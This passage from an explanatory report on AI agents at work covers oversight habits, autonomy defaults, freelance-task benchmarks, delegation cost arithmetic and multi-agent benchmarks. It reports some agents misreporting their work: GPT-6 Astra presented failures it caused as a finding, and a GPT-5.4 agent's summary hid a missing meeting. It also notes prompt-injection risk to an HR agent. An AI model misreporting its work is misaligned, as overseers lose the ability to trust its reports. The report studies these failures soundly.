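This is probably right for many users, but other things could produce the same numbers. Some people may have taken a while to discover the setting. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early, and they may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

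Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more often as tasks got harder, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and takes these results as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and an agent that confidently misreads an invoice, for example, has no reason to ask about it.

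All of this evidence comes from programming. In work that is harder to check, such as drafting a contract, the practice of letting agents run on their own may spread more slowly or produce worse results.

### Have the limits loosened since?

The coding tasks that people give to agents have clearly become longer. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that users gave to Codex. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. For requests estimated to take at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4 to 70.2 per cent.

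The twelvefold rise in five months is too large to dismiss, but these figures describe people with personal accounts, not companies. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the estimates as directional rather than exact. The figures also depend on each user's largest request in a month, and someone who sends five times as many requests is more likely to send one very big one, even if their typical task hasn't changed.

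OpenAI puts no limit on its employees' use of Codex agents. On 11 June, the median employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours, while the heaviest 1 per cent of users ran about 71 hours of agent work by using several agents at once. Agents used by staff at customer companies ran for much less of the day, and two thirds of those staff never had two agents working at the same time during the week studied.

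Vendors are also changing defaults. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that, on most plans, an automated check would by default replace the user's approval of each action. The company extended this to most of its Claude apps in October. Since many users never change a default, these changes could affect behaviour more than a gradual growth in trust.

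Companies' production systems appear to have changed less. *Agentic AI in Industry* (May 2026) draws on interviews with staff at 12 companies and rates each company's most advanced production use on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven companies were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents did bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and people or tests checked the output before it went further. Nobody reported an agent completing a whole stage of the development process alone.

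In October, a case study from the banking-software firm Zafin, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), counted how often the firm's own developers had to step in when using its agent product. Requests took an average of 7.8 rounds of work, including rounds by people, and needed an average of 2.9 human interventions. The medians were five rounds and two interventions. Vendors have an incentive to show their products working unaided, so the intervention count is more credible than most vendors' figures. But it comes from one company in a heavily regulated industry, where people would expect close supervision.

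None of these newer studies repeats the 2025 question about steps, so it is unclear whether the typical limit is still ten. Companies most likely now give agents larger pieces of software work and approve fewer individual actions, while people continue to watch and correct the agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey published in November, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mostly when it strayed from what they had asked for.

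The same survey found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of task. Unless a company sets its own limits, one developer may check every change an agent makes while a colleague using the same agent for similar work looks only at the result.

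## How do people and agents divide a task?

A company can hand over a whole task only if the agent usually returns acceptable work. Agents do this far more often than they did a year ago, but the best still fail on most of the freelance projects researchers have tested them on, so people have to brief them, correct them or check their work.

### What agents can finish alone

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects, most of them from online freelance markets. When the index came out in October 2025, the best of six agents completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The choice of model can therefore nearly double the share of projects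 that an agent finishes.

Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, the agent gets a recorded voiceover and must produce a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

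Three people independently compare the agent's work with the professional's version and vote on whether it passes. To pass, the work must meet the brief at least as well as the professional's and be something a "reasonable client" would accept. Nearly finished projects get no credit. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design. The judges agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time. Agreement was easier because almost all the work failed, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as agents submit more complex work.

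The index leaves out much of what companies do, including projects that involve talking to a client, working in a team, or waiting months for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes back-end software, the code that runs behind a website or app, because judges can't easily inspect it in a browser. This exclusion probably makes agents look worse than they are, since software is their strongest field, but the lack of work with clients and colleagues probably makes them look better. The briefs are also unusually good because the researchers asked the freelancers for any missing information, and an employee assigning a task may not be as thorough.

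Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an early limit of $30 per project for running the agent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by the summer of 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, the limit was $150 for that model and $50 for others. Agents also had up to 24 hours, professional design software and a second agent that criticised each draft. The Center, which develops the index with Scale, has not separated the effects of these changes from those of the models.

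On this index, agents' success rate is no lower on projects that took the professional longer. The agents that the Center tested still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly. They can, however, finish some coding work in minutes that takes a person hours. A manager who gives agents only short jobs may therefore not be giving them the work they do best.

A company's own work may be harder to hand over to agents than the index suggests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements for an employee's work, but every result would have needed revision or been unusable. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22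 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees. The test's tasks depend on house style and on judging which questions are worth asking, which are hard to convey in a written brief. However, Epoch now partly automates one step of a task, basic chart-making, in its daily work. It dropped that exercise from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got the chart right in one try.

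### Five ways to share the work

Most tasks, then, need a person somewhere. Platforms offer several arrangements, which differ mainly in when that person gets involved.

Many teams track their work on a task board, a shared list of jobs showing who is assigned to each, and an agent can take jobs from the same list. On GitHub, a site where developers store code and track tasks, a developer can assign a reported bug to the Copilot agent, which works on it in the background and returns a pull request for review. The developer has little to do between assigning the bug and reviewing the fix, but if the agent misunderstands the task at the start, nobody may notice until the work comes back.

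Agreeing on a plan before work starts can catch a misunderstanding sooner. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the relevant files and proposes its steps, but edits nothing until the user accepts the plan. If an agent handling the invoice for 120 chairs plans to ask the supplier for a refund on twenty of them, a clerk who knows that the buyer agreed to the larger order can correct this in a sentence. Plans are less useful for catching mistakes in the details. The plan for the experiment at Epoch could have looked sensible, because the problem was one badly chosen setting and how the model interpreted the results.

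In a third arrangement, called escalation, the agent works alone until it reaches a case that needs a person. A company can base escalation on the stakes or on the agent's uncertainty. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes a demonstration by ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business processes. The company set up a customer-service agent to pay refunds below $25. An $18 refund went through automatically, but the platform blocked a $40 request because it exceeded the threshold for human review.

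A dollar limit on each refund is easy to set and enforce, but it doesn't limit the number of refunds. A thousand wrong refunds of $18 would cost $18,000 without reaching a person. An agent that escalates when it is uncertain could catch some of these, but only if it recognises that a case is doubtful. A company probably needs both triggers, plus a limit on the total amount refunded.

An agent can also check its work against a rubric before a person sees it, using a feature such as outcomes in Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic gives the example of Spiral, Every's writing agent, whose rubric covers Every's editorial principles and the user's style. Spiral returns only the drafts that pass. Another customer, Wisedocs, uses the feature to grade its agent's document reviews against internal guidelines. Anthropic reports that these reviews now "run 50% faster", but gives no error rate.

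The Remote Labor Index is a good test of how far to trust AI grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3 per cent. On two newer models, the AI judge's pass rates were more than double those of the human judges: 17.9 per cent against 6.25 per cent for GPT-5.5, and 18.8 per cent against 8.33 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

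In one of these projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge had to open the 3D file to see this, and AI judges are still poor at operating 3D software.

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and the agent that criticised drafts improved the results. A grader can therefore help an agent produce a better draft even when a pass from that grader is weak evidence that the work is good. But a company that treats a pass as proof that the work is finished, and drops the human review, risks accepting faulty work.

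In the last arrangement, people and agents share a workspace, as when a team uses one of OpenAI's workspace agents together in Slack. A person and an agent can also work more closely, editing the same document at the same time and discussing it as they go. The person can then correct a sentence as soon as it appears, but has to be present for the whole job.

A company doesn't have to choose one arrangement for everything an agent does. deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, proposes five levels of autonomy:

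- observe, where the agent reads and summarises but changes nothing
- draft, where it makes a recommendation and a person carries it out
- prepare, where it sets up an action and a person approves it
- bounded execution, where it takes low-risk or reversible actions within set limits
- high autonomy, where it runs high-impact processes under continuous monitoring, after the company has explicitly accepted the risk

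The ServiceNow agent could pay an $18 refund at the fourth level and prepare a $40 refund at the third. Setting a level for each action is more work than setting one for the whole agent, but with a single level the company would supervise small refunds too closely or large ones too loosely.

### What happened when people worked with an agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested the shared workspace in a randomised experiment. They recruited 2,234 people in the United States to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and paired each with either another person or an agent. The pairs had 40 minutes to produce as many good ads as they could, with prizes for the best. Both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. The agent could do everything a human could except submit an ad.

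People working with an agent each submitted 50 per cent more ads than people working in human pairs, but a human pair still submitted more in total. For example, if each person in a human pair makes four ads, the pair makes eight, while a person with an agent makes six. The higher output per person therefore doesn't mean an agent was a better partner than a person. Human pairs also had to confirm each submission together, which may have slowed them down.

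The effect on quality was mixed. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale, scoring the text from human–agent teams about 0.32 points higher and the images about 0.14 points lower. They were no more likely to say they would click on one kind of ad than the other. The human–agent teams' texts also resembled each other more, which matters in advertising because a company may prefer a range of ideas to polished versions of the same one.

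Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks. Ju and Aral estimate that better text raised the human–agent teams' click rate by about 1 per cent, too little to show up in the overall comparison. The think tank's main benefit would have been the extra ads, if it had a use for them.

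People working with an agent sent 56 per cent more messages than people with a human partner and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text. Agents wrote 58 per cent of their team's text, compared with 50 per cent for a human partner, and they wrote more in the minutes around a message praising their work. People seem to have learned what the agent was good at by trying it, and then left more of that work to it.

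Human–agent teams that sent more messages about the task, such as instructions and plans, tended to make better ads, while those that engaged in friendly conversation more often tended to make worse ones. Pairs of people who engaged in friendly conversation more often tended to make more ads. Ju and Aral did not assign anyone a style of conversation, so these results don't show that staff should be brisk with agents. People who gave clear instructions may already have been better at making ads.

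A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether adding an agent makes one person faster, which is what most companies want to know. Ju and Aral cite earlier studies that did make this comparison. In one, a chatbot cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent. In another, AI assistance made customer-support workers 15 per cent more productive on average. Those studies suggest that an agent would help too, but a chatbot that only suggests text leaves more of the work and the checking to the person than an agent does.

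The experiment is also dated, because Ju and Aral ran the sessions in October 2024 with GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. Current agents may no longer be weak at images. People seem more likely to keep directing the work and leaving the writing to the agent, because they have more reason to do so as agents improve.

### When does it pay to assign a task?

In a shared workspace, a person works with the agent throughout the job. Assigning the job to the agent frees most of that person's time, but some attempts fail. Whether assignment is worthwhile depends on how often that happens and how serious the failures are.

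Suppose a job takes a person 240 minutes. Briefing an agent takes 10 minutes and reviewing the result takes 30. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole job again. The expected time for the person is then:

10 + 30 + (failure rate × 240) minutes

With a failure rate of 40 per cent, this comes to 136 minutes, which saves 104. The break-even failure rate is 200/240, or about 83 per cent, because redoing the failed work then uses up the 200 minutes left after briefing and review. Assigning work to the agent can therefore save time even if it fails most of the time, as long as the reviewer recognises the failures.

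The best scores on the Remote Labor Index show how much the answer has changed in a year. The table assumes that an agent's failure rate on this four-hour job equals the index failure rate of the best agent at the time.

| Failure rate | Expected time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5 per cent (October 2025) | 274 minutes | 34 minutes lost |
| 84.2 per cent (summer 2026) | 242 minutes | 2 minutes lost |
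| 58.7 per cent (November 2026) | 181 minutes | 59 minutes saved |
| 40 per cent (the example above) | 136 minutes | 104 minutes saved |

These averages cover very different projects, and a company can do better by choosing which tasks to give agents. In the first round of the index, agents did well at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts, but often failed at architecture and game development. A company that records which results it accepts will soon have a failure rate for each kind of task, which is more useful than an overall average.

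The break-even failure rate also depends on how long the job would take a person. If briefing and review still take 40 minutes but the job would take a person only an hour, the rate falls to 33 per cent. Assigning a half-hour job to the agent loses time even if the agent never fails.

Thirty minutes may also be too little for review. The index's judges needed only 11.4 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version. A company's reviewer has no such version, because the company used the agent to avoid producing one. If review takes 90 minutes, the break-even failure rate drops to about 58 per cent, which is almost exactly the best model's failure rate in November.

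However, the person may be able to reuse part of a failed attempt. If half of it is usable, so that finishing the job takes 120 minutes, the expected time at a 40 per cent failure rate falls from 136 minutes to 88. Reusing work is easier with a report that has one weak chapter than with a spreadsheet that has an error somewhere in it, because finding the error can take longer than rebuilding the sheet.

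The calculation so far leaves out the cost of running the agent, which the company pays even when an attempt fails. If Claude Fable 5 had spent the full $150 limit on every project in the index and succeeded on 15.8 per cent of them, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the average of $633 that the professionals charged. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and the success rate has risen since, but on long jobs the cost of running the agent can matter as much as the reviewer's time.

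The example so far also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose the agent still fails 40 per cent of the time, but the reviewer misses a quarter of those failures. The quarter is an assumption, because how often people miss errors varies with the work and the reviewer. In 100 jobs, the agent fails 40. The reviewer catches 30 of these, which the person redoes, and the other 10 go out with errors.

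The person's time falls to 112 minutes per job because nobody redoes the ten bad ones. A company that measures only staff time will see careless review as an improvement.

Whether assignment saves time overall depends on how long the ten errors take to correct. If each takes two hours, they add 12 minutes per job on average, and assignment still saves plenty of time. If each takes 30 hours, perhaps because a wrong figure has gone into a customer's contract, they add 180 minutes. The total is then 292 minutes per job, and the company would have done better to leave the work to the person. Assignment loses time overall when a missed error takes more than 1,280 minutes, or a little over 21 hours, to correct.

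People make mistakes too, so the agent's errors should be compared with those people would have made themselves. If a person working alone would have let through four errors in 100 jobs, the agent adds only six. Assignment would then be the worse choice only if each missed error took up more than about 36 hours. This calculation requires a company to know its staff's error rate, which many have never had a reason to measure.

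## When do several agents work better than one?

Several agents help most when a task divides into parts that don't depend on each other. A company can split a large task among agents that work at the same time, or use a second agent instead of a person to catch the first one's mistakes. Either way it pays for more model use, and in many controlled tests the extra agents made the results no better or clearly worse.

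### Four common arrangements

A lead agent can divide a task, delegate the parts to subagents and combine what they return. In Anthropic's example of an investigation, subagents search release history, error logs, performance figures and support tickets in parallel. Netflix's platform team uses this arrangement to analyse logs from hundreds of software builds in batches and find recurring problems. A company can also mix models this way, as in Every's Spiral, where a small Claude model takes the requests and a larger one writes the drafts.

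In a fixed sequence, each agent does one stage and passes its output to the next. One might read an invoice, another compare it with the order, and a third draft the payment. The main benefit is that each agent starts with only the information its stage needs, while a single agent doing all three stages keeps everything it has read so far in its context.

Specialist agents that delegate to one another work in no fixed order, and no agent is in charge. For example, a human resources (HR) agent can open HR cases but has to ask the IT agent to order a laptop. Companies choose this arrangement mostly to keep permissions separate. An HR agent that follows a prompt injection in an email can't directly access the source code, but the company still has to decide how much access an agent can pass on when it delegates.

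The last arrangement pairs a worker with a checker, such as the grader in Claude Managed Agents. deVadoss argues that a checker is worth having only if it has its own evidence, test or policy, rather than just offering a general second opinion. In the 120-chair example, a checker that rereads the buyer's email will probably reach the same conclusion as the worker. One that looks up the order number in the purchasing system could find that the email was about a different order.

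All four arrangements depend on handoffs, and a handoff can lose information. If an agent reports that the buyer accepted twenty more chairs but leaves out "at the same price", the next agent can't tell that something is missing. Each agent also has to read its own instructions and enough background to start work, which uses tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for). And when one agent states a mistake with confidence, the next agent treats it as fact.

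### How errors compound

Errors compound across the stages of a chain as they do across one agent's steps. If each of n stages succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ, so ten stages at 95 per cent give about 60 per cent.

This formula assumes that the stages fail independently. Suppose instead that five invoices in every hundred are badly scanned and fail at every stage, while the other 95 always pass. Each stage then has a 95 per cent success rate, and so does the whole chain. At the other extreme, every stage fails on a different five invoices, and only 50 of the hundred get through. A company that knows only the success rate of each stage therefore has to test the whole chain to find out whether it will succeed 50 per cent of the time or 95.

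A checker can slow the compounding of errors. If a checker at every stage catches four failures in five, and the worker then tries again with the same 95 per cent chance of success, each stage succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time and all ten stages succeed about 89 per cent of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because a worker that misread a bad scan once will often misread it again.

Handing over to a fresh agent can also raise the success rate, even without a checker. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this as a trade-off in which each handoff may lose some information, but the new agent makes fewer errors because it has less to read. Suppose an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each of its first ten steps right, but only a 97 per cent chance on each of the next ten because its context is filling up. It completes all twenty steps correctly 67 per cent of the time. If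 a fresh agent takes over halfway and also gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 82 per cent, as long as the handoff never loses anything important. Handing over is worthwhile if the handoff itself succeeds more than about 82 per cent of the time.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* tested the model on only one task. There, these two measurements were enough to predict which arrangement would work better, and the divided system's success rate to within 9 percentage points. The model multiplies the probabilities of success at each step, which exaggerated how much a single agent loses over a long task because failures in the test clustered on hard cases.

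### EntCollabBench, a simulated company of 11 agents

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests specialist agents that delegate to one another. Its benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments: IT, HR, customer service, shared services, engineering and an approval centre. Each agent has its own memory, tools and credentials, and the company's systems reject calls from an agent without the right credential. An agent that needs something outside its role has to delegate, and the agent that receives the work gets only the information in the message.

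In 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks, agents change records, send messages or submit code. In the other 100, they approve or reject requests under written policies. A task gives the agents a business goal, such as getting a new analyst ready for the first day, and they have to work out which department does what. Three models do most of the grading by comparing the agents' actions and the resulting database changes with a reference solution, then voting. Their verdict matched human graders' on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

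The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62 per cent of the tasks. Forty of the 300 are workflow tasks with three stages, each with its own instruction and starting agent.

| Model | All 300 tasks | Three-stage workflow tasks finished | Stages passed in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0 per cent | 50.0 per cent | 78.3 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.3 per cent | 45.0 per cent | 70.0 per cent |
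| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7 per cent | 50.0 per cent | 69.2 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 per cent | 45.0 per cent | 63.3 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3 per cent | 5.0 per cent | 41.7 per cent |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each finished half of the three-stage tasks, but DeepSeek passed more stages. The stage totals can differ because a model may pass zero, one or two stages of a task before failing one, after which every later stage in that task also counts as failed.

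The forty tasks have 120 stages in total. DeepSeek passed 94 stages, 60 of them in the twenty tasks it finished. The other 34 came from its twenty failed tasks, with at most two in each, so between 14 and 17 of those tasks must have failed at the last stage. Claude passed 83 stages, 23 of them in tasks it failed, so only between 3 and 11 of its failed tasks reached the last stage.

DeepSeek was hardly more reliable than Claude at each stage. In every failed task, one stage failed on its own, and the rules then automatically failed any later stages. Excluding these automatic failures, DeepSeek passed 94 of 114 stages (82 per cent) and Claude 83 of 103 (81 per cent). Claude mostly failed earlier in the task. A late failure leaves a company with less work to finish but more changed records and sent emails to check.

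The stages also differed in difficulty. On average across the models, 77 per cent of these tasks were still on track after the first stage, 61 per cent after the second and 25 per cent after the third. Only about 40 per cent of the tasks that reached the last stage passed it. A calculation that used the same value of p for every stage would not have shown this difference.

### Missing handoffs and wrong records

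The last stage often involves sending an email, creating a calendar event and handing a final update to another agent. In multi-stage workflow tasks, the GPT-5.4 agent responsible for emails and meetings passed only 10 of its 31 evaluations. In one run it sent the email correctly but entered "alice@techcorp.com" as the calendar's name instead of "alice-primary". The calendar returned an error, and the agent carried on without fixing it. Its closing summary listed the finished work but didn't mention that the meeting was missing, so a manager who read only the summary would have thought everything was done.

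Other final stages failed because an agent did not keep to its role. One run with the model Qwen3.5-122B completed the email and the meeting, but an agent then tried to update a knowledge article itself instead of delegating the update to the agent with the tools for it.

Yu and colleagues found three kinds of delegation failure. Sometimes an agent didn't delegate at all. Sometimes it left out material the other agent needed, such as when it asked for a new article but didn't send the text. Sometimes it delegated too early. For example, one developer agent told the testing agent to change a file on a branch (a separate copy of the code) that did not exist yet, then created the branch but never repeated the request.

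These failures can make the receiving agent look incompetent. The knowledge-base agent had the lowest pass rate of the operational roles in most models. It passed 64 per cent of its evaluations when it started the task, but 34 to 55 per cent when another agent started it. A company that tests each agent separately would miss much of this problem and might replace the wrong agent.

Wrong records are probably the most harmful failure, because the result looks like finished work. In one task, an agent had to update an existing incident, INC_051. It searched with a tool that takes a different kind of number, found nothing, concluded that the incident did not exist and created a new one, INC_101. The other agents updated an HR case, sent emails and scheduled a meeting as instructed, but they used the wrong incident, and the original was never updated. Several models made the same kind of mistake.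 A company could prevent some of these mistakes by not letting an agent create a record when its task is to update one.

Accurate agents could also use a lot of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an average of 3.6 million input tokens for each three-stage workflow task it completed, partly because its agents kept consulting each other and rechecking finished work. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 1.4 million. In an approval task with MiMo-V2-Flash, the legal agent read the same ethics document 500 times and used 104 million input tokens before it ran out of context. A limit on tokens or tool calls per task would have stopped it much sooner.

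Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of such failures in their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) draws on it to sort errors into faults in the specification, misalignment between agents and failures of verification. The article request without any text is a case of misalignment, and the calendar error that nobody followed up is a failure of verification. *AgentCollabBench* uses 900 technical tasks to isolate particular risks, such as an agent abandoning an instruction under pressure from other agents or a false belief spreading among them. It addresses cases where an agent silently drops a constraint but the final output still looks correct, which a grader that checks only the output would miss.

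EntCollabBench is a simulation with tasks built from templates, and its databases are tidier than most companies' records. The models tested date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones. Most importantly, Yu and colleagues did not give the same tasks to one agent with access to everything, so their results show where divided work fails but not whether a single agent would have done better.

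### One agent against several

Kim and colleagues made that comparison in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task. They gave the single agent and each team the same tools, prompts and overall budget, so the single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team. They tested four kinds of team: a lead agent with subagents, agents that worked separately, agents that debated each other, and a mixture of lead agent and debate.

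| Type of task | Success with one agent | Success with a lead agent and subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Common business tasks | 63 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Finding information on the web | 32 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Fixing software | 52 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Command-line tasks | 34 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 per cent | 28 per cent |

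Financial analysis benefited from several agents because it divides easily into separate tasks. One subagent could read the news and regulatory announcements, another could read the company's filings, and a third could look at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered each less thoroughly.

On the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, all four team arrangements scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. It then used much of its budget on messages about a job that needed three steps.

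Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did about as well as one agent (0.3 per cent worse) but took many more turns. One agent took 7.2 turns on average, teams with a lead agent took 27.7, and teams that combined a lead agent with debate took 44.3.

The study reports that agents working separately "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a lead agent. These figures, based on the agents' logs, estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more results are wrong. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53 per cent with one agent to 63 per cent with separate agents.

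A lead agent can prevent some loss of context. Kim and colleagues found that agents forgot or ignored necessary information at a rate of 8.3 per cent under a lead agent, compared with 16 to 25 per cent for a single agent working alone. The lead agent had to combine the other agents' findings, which gave it a chance to notice gaps.

### Does a stronger agent still need help?

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to help when one agent succeeds at a type of task less than about 45 per cent of the time, and to hurt above that. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat one agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each combination had only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and the evidence for the threshold is weaker after accounting for the similarity of results from the same benchmark.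 The command-line tasks are a partial exception, because one agent's success rate was well below the threshold and adding a lead agent still made results worse. The strongest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's agents will pass 45 per cent on many more tasks. If the rule holds, teams now help on fewer tasks.

The 45 per cent rule did not hold in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, simulated about 7,950 conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared one agent with a team of three: one that planned and talked to the customer, one that used the database and one that advised on policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. Its average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage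 points. In the two cases where the rule predicts a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

Part of this loss comes from the team's design. The planning agent could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planner's instructions for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full test with it, and they used fairly small models. The result is strong evidence against this particular team, but weaker evidence against customer service teams generally. It does show how a sensible-looking division of roles can go wrong when the planner is separated from the tools and cannot check its own instructions. Preventing wrong changes to the database would have been a good reason to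 have a policy adviser, but the team didn't measurably reduce them.

Some of the apparent benefit of teams comes from comparing them with too little work by one agent. Five agents make at least five attempts at a problem, so a fair comparison should let one agent try several times as well. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies to see whether their comparisons were fair in this way. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time, and the most common answer from five separate attempts was right 74.7 per cent of the time. The debate also used more resources than the five separate attempts. Across the audit, 53 of the 123 advantages that teams had over a single attempt disappeared when the single agent got several attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than baselines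 with repeated attempts or a matched budget.

Voting works only when several agents can give the same answer, as in a multiple-choice test or a calculation. Five drafts of a contract will all differ, and a company can't pay a supplier five times to compare the results. Debate often disappoints because agents that all have the same documents can't add any information by discussing them. They can learn from each other only if they know different things, as they do when each has access to different systems. Even then, they have to pass on the right facts. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among debating agents, they scored worse than random guessing on questions with four possible answers.

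### Tasks with parts that depend on each other

The benchmarks in these comparisons may be unfair to teams, because many of their tasks are hard to divide among agents. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 tasks from each of three common benchmarks. In two of them, including the software benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, 98 per cent of the tasks were either a single piece of work or mostly a sequence of steps.

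Chen and colleagues therefore built 48 tasks in business operations and software engineering, each with several substantial parts that depend on each other. They ran a single agent and four ready-made multi-agent systems on each of two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash. No combination finished more than three tasks, so a score that gives credit for partial progress is more useful than a count of finished tasks.

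One multi-agent system, Meta-Team, beat the single agent with both models, scoring 22.6 per cent against 17.7 per cent with GPT-6 Luna and 23.9 per cent against 21.9 per cent with DeepSeek-Flash. The other three multi-agent systems scored below 10 per cent. The choice of multi-agent system therefore mattered more than the choice between one agent and several, so a company that gets poor results from one can conclude little about the others.

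Meta-Team's advantage was largest in project work, where it scored 43 per cent with GPT-6 Luna, compared with 26 per cent for one agent. In finance it did worse than one agent, scoring 12 per cent compared with 21. Kim and colleagues found a large gain in financial analysis, but their agents collected information from separate sources, whereas in MAC-Bench one part of the work can change what another part needs. With only eight tasks in each category, the difference could also be partly chance.

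### When the extra agents are worth their cost

Several agents usually cost more than one, though not always. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) compared a fixed program, one agent and several agents on the same 42 assignments. In the final version of the test, all three followed the rules equally well. Model costs were $0 for the program, $2.13 for one agent and $5.63 for several. When a company can write down all the rules for a task, a fixed program may be the cheapest choice.

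*A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) found the opposite for tokens. The single agent used roughly four times as many as the team, with similar accuracy, because its prompt contained the instructions for every role each time it ran, while the team loaded only the instructions it needed. A single agent that looked up its instructions when required could probably avoid much of the extra token use, so this is more an argument against long prompts than for several agents.

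Most of these experiments measure accuracy but not speed. If four subagents each search one source for ten minutes at the same time, the search takes ten minutes instead of forty. During an outage, the time saved may justify using several times as many tokens, even if the answer is no better. Subagents save the most time when they only read. If they change the same records, they have to wait for each other or risk undoing each other's work.

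There are also reasons to separate agents besides accuracy and speed. deVadoss recommends starting with a single supervised agent and splitting it only for a lasting reason, such as different owners, different access to tools, more sensitive data, separate tests or a separate release schedule. A company might accept a lower success rate to keep payroll data away from an agent that reads emails from strangers. It would then need to budget for failures at the boundary between the agents and the work of finding them.

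A company that hopes to get better results from several agents should first give one agent the same budget and compare the two arrangements on its own work. This comparison takes more jobs than most pilots include. The company would need about 350 jobs for each arrangement to reliably tell a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one, or somewhat fewer if both arrangements do the same jobs.

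## What should an agent be allowed to do, and in whose name?

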